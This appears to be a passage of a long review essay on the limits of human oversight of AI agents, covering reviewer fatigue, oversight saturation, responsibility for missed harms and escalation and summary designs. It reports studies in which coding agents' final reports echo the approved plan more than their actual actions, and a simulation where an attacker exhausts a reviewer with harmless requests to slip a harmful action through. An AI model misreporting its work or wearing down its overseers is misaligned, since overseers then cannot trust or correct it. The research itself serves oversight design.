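Checking AI's work can also tire the people who do it. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, published by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues in Harvard Business Review in March 2026, reports a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by researchers at Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. Of the workers who used AI, 14% said they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*. The researchers called this fatigue “brain fry”. Some workers described a buzzing feeling, difficulty focusing, slower decisions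 and headaches.

Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that people whose work with AI required a lot of oversight put in 14% more mental effort than others, and reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. ITPro says the comparison group did little such oversight. People who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, while those who used four or more reported a sharp drop. Of the people with brain fry, 34% intended to leave their jobs, compared with 25% of the rest.

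The survey is a useful warning, but it can't establish that overseeing AI caused the overload. Participants answered it only once, so the results don't show which came first. A badly organised job may leave someone with too much information, too many tools and too many outputs to check. People may also pick up a fourth tool because they are already falling behind.

The 14% who reported brain fry include anyone who had "ever" felt it, so one bad afternoon counts as much as months of exhaustion. The question also named AI as the cause, so people had to judge why they were tired as well as report that they were. The 19% higher rating for overload does not measure how many problems people missed. Some said that they made more small mistakes, but the published figures do not include a test of their work.

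It is unclear how many of these people supervised agents. ITPro describes oversight as directly overseeing AI agents, but Rogelberg's example of heavy oversight is reading and interpreting text from a language model, in contrast to having an agent complete administrative tasks. Some of the 19% may therefore come from people checking a chatbot's reports.

Self-rated productivity is also unreliable. Wu and colleagues mention an experiment in which experienced developers believed AI tools had made them faster when they had taken 19% longer. The experiment used tools from early 2025, and current ones may well save time, but the result shows how far people can misjudge their own speed.

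In Wu and colleagues' own survey, 83% of the developers said agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. The hardest tasks included understanding code they had not written and keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents. These answers are compatible if agents take over the easier work and leave developers a smaller amount of harder work, in which case developers may finish earlier but be more tired.

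Whether people finish earlier may depend on what their employer does with the time saved. Rogelberg describes a study in which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed a 200-person technology firm for eight months. AI tools increased the employees' workload, which led to more burnout. Following people over time gives better evidence than a single survey, but the study covered only one firm.

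### Does the work wear down the ability to do it?

A tired reviewer can recover overnight, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that there is also a slower and more serious decline, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". To supervise an agent, a person needs to follow what it is doing, think critically about it and know the work well enough to recognise a mistake. Long use of AI weakens these abilities, they argue, because the person practises them less. This argument extends Bainbridge's irony of automation from pilots and plant operators to office workers.

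The evidence cited for the claim includes studies in which people who used AI lost skills, thought less critically or relied on it too much. It also includes early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions, and the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues described.

Most of this evidence is about people who use AI to do a task, so applying it to people who oversee agents is an inference. Someone who lets a model write an essay practises neither writing nor checking, whereas a developer who spends a year looking for agents' mistakes practises checking every day and might get better at it, even while getting worse at writing code. Reduced brain connectivity during a task is weak evidence of a lasting loss of ability. To show that oversight causes the decline, researchers would need to test how many planted errors the same people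 catch before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with similar people who did other work.

Anthropic's testers got worse at refusing dangerous commands within a single session. Tiredness, habit or growing trust could explain that, and a break might restore their attention. Someone who had lost the skill, however, would miss the problem even when rested.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which is more speculative and which they do not measure in any deployed system. AI companies often train their systems on people's reactions. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, and a company treats their approvals as a sign of good work, training may favour agents that produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Overseers would then have even less reason to look closely. Each step is plausible, and nobody would have to intend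 the result. A company could break the loop by checking approvals against an independent measure of quality.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is unfolding. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These differences make the task harder, but people may still be able to learn it. The experienced users who let agents run and interrupt them more often have clearly adapted in some way, though it is unclear whether they now catch more of what matters.

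### When agents produce more than anyone can review

Tiredness and lost skill matter more as the amount of work grows, and a company can add agents much faster than reviewers. Reid and colleagues use the term *oversight saturation* for what happens when agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow. They expect automation bias and approval fatigue, and they expect some reviewers to stop engaging with the work. Over time, reviewers may also lose the knowledge they need to judge it. They warn that all this can happen long before any failure reveals it.

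The fan-out formulas help explain why saturation can stay hidden. Suppose each agent sends 20 requests an hour, and reading one properly takes 40 seconds. Three agents give the operator 40 minutes of work an hour. Nine agents would give 120 minutes, so a conscientious operator would fall further behind every hour, and everyone would see the queue grow. But an operator who approves each request in two seconds gets through all 180 in six minutes. Utilisation falls to 10%, no agent has to wait, and a manager who looks only at these figures might decide that the operator could handle more agents. A drone operator usually can't skip so much of the work, because someone still has to find a lost drone.

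Reid and colleagues separate this problem of quantity from *oversight illegibility*, in which a reviewer can read each agent's log but can't work out what the whole system did. Agents pass tasks and partial results to one another, so no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. At the clinic, one agent might report that it needs realistic data, a second that it has found some, and a third that all the tests pass. Each message would be true and easy to read. As with the repair vans after the storm, a reviewer who read the three logs separately could miss the problem, even with unlimited time.

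Reid and colleagues do not measure how many agents or requests it takes to overload a reviewer. Anthropic's experiment is weak evidence that 50 requests in a session may be enough to make people careless, but its testers took little care to begin with.

### Has anyone counted the ethical problems that people miss?

None of these studies measures how often people who supervise AI agents miss an ethical problem. Anthropic's testers faced dangerous commands, whose wording gave them at least some clue to the danger. Respondents to the "brain fry" survey reported how they felt. Dhanorkar and colleagues asked developers how they worked but did not check what the developers had overlooked.

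The nearest evidence concerns private information. Wu and colleagues' survey covered seven types of action, including access to personal, customer or other restricted data. The share of developers who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets, such as passwords, to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The share for restricted data fell within that range. These developers would often not have known whether the agent had good reason to use the data, though their approval may still have been right.

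In the same survey, 68% of developers were very or extremely concerned that agents might leak personal data. Those who were more concerned were more likely to take some precautions, such as removing sensitive details before giving an agent its instructions, but they did not use more safeguards on what the agent could do.

Salerno and colleagues' respondents were firmer. When asked which permissions they would never grant, 62% named access to sensitive data and 59% named email or other personal information. The question described the data for them, but the developer at the clinic would have to apply the same rule to a request that shows only a script's name.

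## Who is responsible for what an overloaded operator misses?

Suppose the third delivery drone lands at the street party and breaks a child's arm. The log shows that the operator could have stopped the landing with one click but was handling help requests from two other drones. The operator had the authority to prevent the accident but no time to use it. The company had made this likely by giving one person eight drones to monitor.

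### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful human control* began as a principle for autonomous weapons: people, not computers, should control decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two conditions that any autonomous system must meet:

- *Tracking*: the system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If there were a strong reason to act differently, it would act differently.
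- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

Tracking depends on what a system would do in other circumstances, so a good record does not prove it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs, but got good results only because most of the wolves stood in snow. Similarly, a drone fleet may have made ten thousand landings without an injury because it avoids crowds, or only because it has never encountered one.

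This can be tested only with a case where the right response is different. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was in effect such a test. The testers approved most of the commands, so their approval tracked the danger badly, while the automatic check blocked most of them. Because the condition applies to the whole system, software can make up for some of what people miss, provided it responds to the reasons people care about.

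The drone fleet might be under meaningful human control on a quiet afternoon, when the operator would notice the crowd, but not during a busy minute. Workload can therefore remove meaningful human control even though the software and the operator's authority stay the same. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how much responsiveness is enough, so the company cannot use their theory to decide whether to assign four drones or eight. But under their theory, the company cannot defend itself just by pointing out that the operator had a stop button.

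Tracing is the idea that responsibility can go back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for choosing to drink before driving. Responsibility would go back to the drone operator if they had muted the alerts to watch a film, or to a manager who had doubled the fleet to save wages.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers should make this check possible. Operators can hardly check this unless someone tells them how many requests to expect. An employee who would lose their job by refusing the shift also has less choice than a driver who orders a drink.

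Sometimes nobody meets the tracing condition. The drone's engineers may know that it cannot detect crowds but assume that the operator watches every landing. The operator may accept responsibility for the landings but believe that the drone would sound an alarm. This leaves a *responsibility gap*, because no one both understands the drone and expects to answer for it.

Declaring someone responsible does not by itself close the responsibility gap, and a rule that moves responsibility up the hierarchy can overload the people higher up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed six matters a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. They include whether civilians may be present, whether staff could switch the weapon off immediately and whether an enemy could tamper with it. Saxon warned that considering them all would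 add to the demands on a general who already has too much to think about.

People can also do wrong with a system that meets both conditions. Suppose the company's managers know that eight drones per operator will lead to injuries and decide to pay compensation because it costs less than a second operator. The fleet then does what they intend, and they understand the consequences. On this theory, the managers are to blame because they are in control.

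### The moral crumple zone

After an accident, people often blame whoever was nearest to the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. An operator who serves as a *moral crumple zone* takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, and the indirect reading suggested there was plenty. The operators, surrounded by alarms, shut off the emergency pumps and made the accident much worse. Early news reports blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made mistakes, but points out that other people had designed the misleading display and that managers had put off dealing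 with a pipe that had been clogging for weeks.

Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the plane stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The autopilot had met its certification standard by handing over control, so the pilots seemed to be the only part of the system that had failed.

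Elish describes how the public and the press assign blame, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents cannot show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while reporting to its operators that it had delivered none. The press blamed the computer. The operators could not have known about the fault, and months of investigation had identified the manufacturer's responsibility before the story became public.

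A company and its operator can both be responsible for an accident, and blaming one does not necessarily reduce the other's responsibility. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. In its final report, the NTSB criticised both the driver's distraction and Uber's poor supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

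That driver had too little to do. When an operator is overloaded, the employer's share of the responsibility can be harder to see. Suppose a careful operator misses two in every 100 dangerous landings with four drones, but 20 in every 100 with eight. Then 18 of the 20 misses would not have happened with the smaller fleet, though nobody can say which 18. Investigators who examine each accident separately will find each time that the operator did not look. It would be fairer to ask what a careful person could have done with that workload, and separately whether the employer should have allowed it.

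### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot's software classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and did little to prepare them for false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as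 its path changed.

The board also found causes that the crew could not have corrected in that minute. The software's definition of a hostile missile was too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider view of the airspace that other units had. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, much of the responsibility traces back to people who made decisions before the Tornado took off.

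The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the main fighting, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that it mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. There would be about four false alarms for nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the alarms would be friendly aircraft. No single battery saw all the flights, but the example shows why trusting the system was a poor general rule.

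The second shooting shows how easily a person's part in a decision can change. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). By then, crews were keeping their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The officer had unknowingly removed the safeguard, and the crew would have had to use the switch almost immediately to stop it from firing.

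The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot's major actions, with changes to the software, displays and training. More control would help only if operators also had the time and information to use it. Nobody measured the crews' workload, so the shootings are better evidence about haste and misplaced trust than about overload. The shootings are also not a clear case of one person supervising many interacting agents, because each crew was operating one weapon system in crowded airspace.

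### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that at one stage Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people, and that a check of several hundred cases had found about 10% to be errors. After that check, according to the report, officers could treat Lavender's output much like an order.

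Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One said he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". Such a check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male police officer, a militant's male relative or a man who had been given a militant's old phone.

The army denied the central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently under international law. The public evidence does not settle the dispute, but records of how long each review took and what the officer opened would help.

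If the officers' account is accurate, the problem differs from the Patriot's. A crew that believes a missile is approaching cannot take another hour to decide. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,170 hours, or about eight weeks for twenty analysts working 40 hours a week. The comparison is rough, because not every name led to an attack and ten minutes might still be too short. But it suggests that reviews were limited to 20 seconds largely because of decisions about staffing and pace, and the officers did describe pressure from above to produce more targets.

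Their superiors would then bear much of the responsibility. If commanders knew about the error rate and accepted it, the system was carrying out their intentions, and under the theory of tracking and tracing they would be the ones in control. The reviewing officers would also bear some blame, because approving an attack on someone after a check that could not detect most errors is a serious act even under orders.

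The report on Lavender describes one system that produced names and others that helped to locate people, with officers handling a stream of cases. This is not clearly a case of many interacting agents either, but it is comparable to monitoring a fleet in the number of cases and the time available for each.

### What US military policy requires

US policy does not require a person to approve every use of force. The main document is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued in January 2023. Its central rule is that these systems must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use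 a weapon. The weapon may then select individual targets by itself.

The directive also requires realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, once before development and again before use. The directive does not set a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of weapons per operator.

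Some defensive systems that a person supervises are exempt from senior approval, such as those that protect a base against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption makes military sense because human reactions may be too slow for such attacks. But it covers situations in which the supervisor, like the Patriot crews, has very little time to notice a mistake.

Newer systems could send commanders more proposals. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026. Its AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

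Richard and colleagues warn that having an operator does not guarantee oversight. When agents delegate work to one another, activity speeds up, leaving less time to catch a failure before it affects what commanders see. The researchers do not assess whether people can supervise such systems, partly because this would require experiments with human participants, which the test methods they reviewed do not cover. Tests of the software alone therefore cannot show whether an operator can provide the promised oversight.

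### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems. These include software that screens job applicants or ranks emergency patients, but the Act does not cover military systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as amended in July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

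- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

Article 14 does not limit how many systems or decisions one person may oversee, or set a minimum time for each. The closest it comes to a workload limit is a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule does not limit how many matches each person checks, so two overloaded people could satisfy it.

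A limit might still follow from more general duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of *deployers*, the organisations that use the systems. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A rejected applicant could argue that someone who reviews 400 applications a day lacks that support. The employer could reply that the same article leaves it free to organise its own resources.

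Providers could settle the matter by specifying a maximum workload as one of their oversight measures, because deployers have to follow the instructions for use. But a company that sells screening software by promising to save staff time has little reason to tell customers to hire more reviewers.

Article 14 of the AI Act places the duty to deal with automation bias on providers, but Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that providers control only some of its causes. Providers control the design and the instructions, while deployers control other causes, including workload and the working environment. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act can plausibly be read as giving deployers a similar duty for the causes they control, though the text does not say so explicitly.

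They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to issue a warning. A warning about automation bias doesn't give a reviewer more time. Knowing about a risk doesn't guarantee care either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review.

Enforcement would be difficult because a single bad decision rarely proves that someone relied too much on the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the conditions of the work, including when the overseer made each decision. Approvals two seconds apart would suggest overreliance, but they could also make the overseer look careless unless investigators asked how many cases the employer had assigned.

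It may also be unclear what the overseer should have decided. Suppose ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the software selects three women and four men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. If the provider treats anything under 80% as a sign of unfairness, the overseer has a reason to investigate. But selecting one more woman would make the rates equal, so an employer might judge the original list fair. EU discrimination law does not depend on the provider's threshold. So it could be hard to show that the overseer had missed anything.

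These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed key obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for those on AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

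One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one, on quality management, had appeared. The remaining standards could still include useful guidance on workload. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that they refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

A person assigned to oversee a system may do little in practice. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy regulator, examines mistaken assumptions about oversight, including the assumption that people who supervise automated decisions have the means and the authority to change them. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help. Advisers could formally override it, but they had too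 much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an employer can rush its staff. From 2016 to 2019, it compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices, many of them wrong. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many processed them without a proper check.

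A lighter workload would not guarantee fair decisions either. The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with advice from a fair AI system and others from a biased one. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the biased advice, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, draws a stronger conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can therefore do harm by making flawed systems seem safe enough to use. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the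 officials who chose the algorithm.

Green's criticism applies especially to overloaded operators. An agency could double the number of cases per reviewer and still truthfully say that a person had approved every decision. The rule would then offer less protection without being any less reassuring.

There are still good reasons to keep oversight rules. Abolishing them would not make agencies withdraw their flawed systems, and some agencies might let the software decide alone. People do catch some errors, especially those that designers did not foresee. Someone who has been treated unfairly also needs a person with the power to change the decision. Duties to keep logs and train overseers can provide evidence against an employer that gives those overseers an impossible job. The EDPS therefore treats oversight as one safeguard among several, and says it cannot make up for a system that does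 not work properly.

Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before they begin. He does not propose simply removing people from these decisions, but an agency with one reviewer for 400 cases a day would have to show that someone with that workload catches the errors it relies on them to catch. If it could not, it would need more reviewers, fewer cases or a better system, and could no longer cite the reviewer as a reason to trust its existing system.

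## Which designs save the operator's attention for the decisions that need it?

An employer that can't hire more reviewers can try to make better use of the ones it has. Software can filter or condense the agents' requests, managers can settle some decisions before the shift starts, and a system can monitor the operator for signs of falling behind. Most of these designs save attention by keeping information or decisions from the operator, so they can also hide a case that needed a person's judgment.

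### Choosing what to escalate

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models why having agents ask a person about every action could let more dangerous actions through. A program called a *guard* gives each action that a coding agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and the rest wait for a person. A lower threshold sends the person more requests, and each request uses up some of their attention.

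Turan assumes that a reviewer's reliability depends on how many requests they have already handled:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

- r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action.
- ℓ is the number of requests so far.
- C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before they start to tire.

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 80% of them at the 35th and 20% from the 65th onwards. A dangerous action can get through if the guard scores it too low to escalate, or if the reviewer is too tired to notice it. Lowering the threshold for escalation means the guard misses fewer dangerous actions, but it also sends the reviewer more requests, so the reviewer misses more.

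Turan tried this out on 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and an AI model scored the others. A simulated reviewer then handled whatever the guard escalated at each threshold:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the guard escalates everything |
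|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the same equation, each extra request sent to a reviewer who is past capacity lowers the chance of catching each later dangerous action by 2 percentage points, until reliability reaches its minimum. If five dangerous requests are still to come, one extra request now causes about 0.1 additional misses on average. A reviewer who is still 80% reliable should therefore see the extra request only if there is more than about a one-in-eight chance that it is dangerous.

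Turan tested no people and acknowledges that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire in this way. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue. Real reviewers may start out much worse, since Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

The safest guard escalated 64% of Turan's actions, which is unsurprising because about two-thirds of them needed a person's attention. In ordinary work, where nearly all requests are harmless, the safest share to escalate would probably be far lower, so 64% is not a good target.

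Someone also has to set the threshold for what counts as risky, which is an ethical decision made before the operator sees any request. Turan set a penalty of 1 for an unnecessary request, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that the guard should have blocked. If reviewers never tired, escalating almost everything would give the lowest total penalty. When an AI model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one labelled 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one 87.

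An attacker could also deliberately tire the reviewer. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer had a capacity of 25 and a harmful action came after 50 harmless ones. If the guard escalated 88% of harmless actions, the harmful one got through 40% of the time. If it escalated 26%, the attack only began to work at about 100 harmless actions.

Turan's remedy lets more actions go ahead without review. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, does the opposite. If escalations surge, the system narrows what the agents may do or requires a second approver. This causes more delay, but an operator's fatigue doesn't give the agents more freedom. The proposal would also record every approval under a person's name, which would make careless approvers easier to identify but could also make overloaded ones easier to blame.

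Both approaches depend on recognising which actions are risky. The third delivery drone's software detected nothing unusual about landing beside the street party, so a guard that relied on the same information would have given the landing a low risk score.

### A coordinating agent that summarises

Zhou's OrchVis, the coordinating agent for teams of AI programs, filters by goals instead of actions. It turns the user's instructions into goals with conditions that a computer can check, such as a ticket under $400. Other agents do the work, and OrchVis hides their individual steps unless the user asks to see them. It reports whether each goal has been met and calculates a score:

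S = (hard conditions met ÷ all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met ÷ all soft conditions)

Hard conditions are requirements, soft conditions are preferences, and λ sets how much the preferences count. When two goals conflict, OrchVis pauses only the affected work and suggests solutions with their likely costs and risks.

This could help with the repair vans that left Hillside without heating, because a coordinating agent can see all four vans' visits together. But OrchVis checks only the conditions it has. Suppose the city made equal treatment of districts one of four soft conditions and set λ at 0.5. A perfect day would score 1.5, and a day on which nobody visited Hillside, leaving eight homes cold, would still score 1.375. If the city instead required at least one visit to each district with cold homes, OrchVis would report that the vans had missed a goal.

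Written summaries lose detail too. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of 5,851 real sessions and found that the reports referred to only about one action in eleven.

That figure makes the reports look worse than they are. A useful summary leaves out most actions, and the method matched each statement to at most one action, so "I updated all the tests" would count as one even if it covered twenty. Operators should worry more that reports were equally complete whether or not a session later needed human correction, which means a brief report is not a warning sign. The further agents departed from the original plan, the more closely their reports resembled the plan relative to what the agents did, so an operator who approved the plan may later read a report that just repeats it.

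Better summaries may save time without helping people catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though there were only two. The researchers then tried several kinds of summary, and people found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the process had seemed reasonable.

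The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The study was too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

A list of assumptions could still help with ethical decisions. The developer at the clinic would have a much better chance of stopping the agent if its summary included "I assumed I could use real patients' records". But the agent has to recognise this as an assumption worth reporting. A separate program could instead search the log for choices that the agent never mentioned. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether such programs can find these choices and the evidence for them.

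### Limits, whole plans and irreversible acts

Unlike guards and summaries, limits set in advance can protect people even when nobody recognises the ethical question. If the clinic's coding agents can't access patients' records, it doesn't matter whether the developer notices a suspicious script. Limits can also spread out the operator's work. A rule that only two drones may descend at once prevents five landings from needing attention at the same moment, and it requires no judgement about crowds.

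Strict limits also block harmless actions. If agents can ask for exceptions, the operator will again have some requests to review, and may start approving those out of habit too.

Operators can also reduce interruptions by reviewing a whole plan or a batch of finished work at once. Users of Claude Code reject plans much more often than single actions, which suggests that plans give them something they can judge. But an agent may depart from an approved plan, so the operator also needs to check its work at sensible points along the way.

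Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model that chooses when a user should check an agent's work. Checking every step takes a lot of time, but checking only at the end can mean redoing most of the task. If an agent makes a mistake at step 5 of 30, a check at the end finds it after 25 more steps, while a check at step 10 finds it after five. The model places checks to minimize the expected total time, including the time to find mistakes, correct them and repeat the work.

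In a test with 48 people, this schedule cut the average time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. But saving time is the wrong aim for actions the agent can't undo, such as sending someone private information. A late check is less of a problem for work the agent can redo, such as a spreadsheet.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) argues that people need to take part in an agent's decisions while it makes them. In an evaluation with 16 people, participants understood a spreadsheet task and their own role in it differently when they could intervene at each step than when they used an ordinary agent. This involvement may be worthwhile for someone with one important spreadsheet. An operator who took part in every decision of eight agents would soon run out of time, so it makes sense to reserve it for a few decisions.

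Irreversible actions are a natural choice for confirmation requests. Of the 355,942 actions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, only 1,148 matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders or overwriting shared code. If agents had asked for confirmation only before these, users would have seen about one request every five sessions, which is rare enough that they might well have read each one.

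However, copying patients' records into a shared folder would not be on that list. The developer could delete the copy but couldn't make colleagues forget what they had read. Similarly, a drone that lands on someone can take off again, but that doesn't undo any injury. Designers should therefore ask whether people could recover from the harm as well as whether the machine could reverse the action.

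For these few decisions, the system can also make the operator think before answering. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or asking them what evidence would change their mind. This takes time, so adding it to every request would be a mistake. Early evidence also suggests that people tend to prefer systems that don't slow them down this way.

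### Sensing when the operator is busy

All the designs so far treat the operator as equally able to help throughout the shift, apart from Turan's allowance for fatigue. *Adaptive automation* changes how much a machine does as the operator's condition or the situation changes.

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, tested adaptive automation on 12 air traffic control students in Toulouse. Software estimated each student's workload from brain activity recorded by scalp electrodes, having learned how that activity differed between three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. When the estimate passed a threshold, the radar screen showed only critical alarms, hid aircraft that would not enter the student's area, highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was speaking and made collision warnings more noticeable.

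The students reacted faster with the system on. Their brain signals also indicated a lower workload during hard traffic, though the difference in their own workload ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). The experiment did not test a simplified screen that stayed on all the time, so the students may have benefited from the simpler screen regardless of when it appeared.

The same technique can also give people more to do when their attention fades. In *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019), 14 professional controllers supervised highly automated air traffic. When their brain signals suggested low vigilance, the system handed back some tasks, such as accepting each incoming aircraft by hand. The share of time they spent in low vigilance fell from 60% to 39%, and they looked at new aircraft sooner.

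What the software learned to detect is less certain. The researchers trained it on the assumption that controllers were alert in the first five minutes of a practice session and inattentive in the last five, so it may partly have learned to recognise how long someone had been sitting there. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not compare the system with one that returned tasks at random moments.

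#### Errors, delays and privacy

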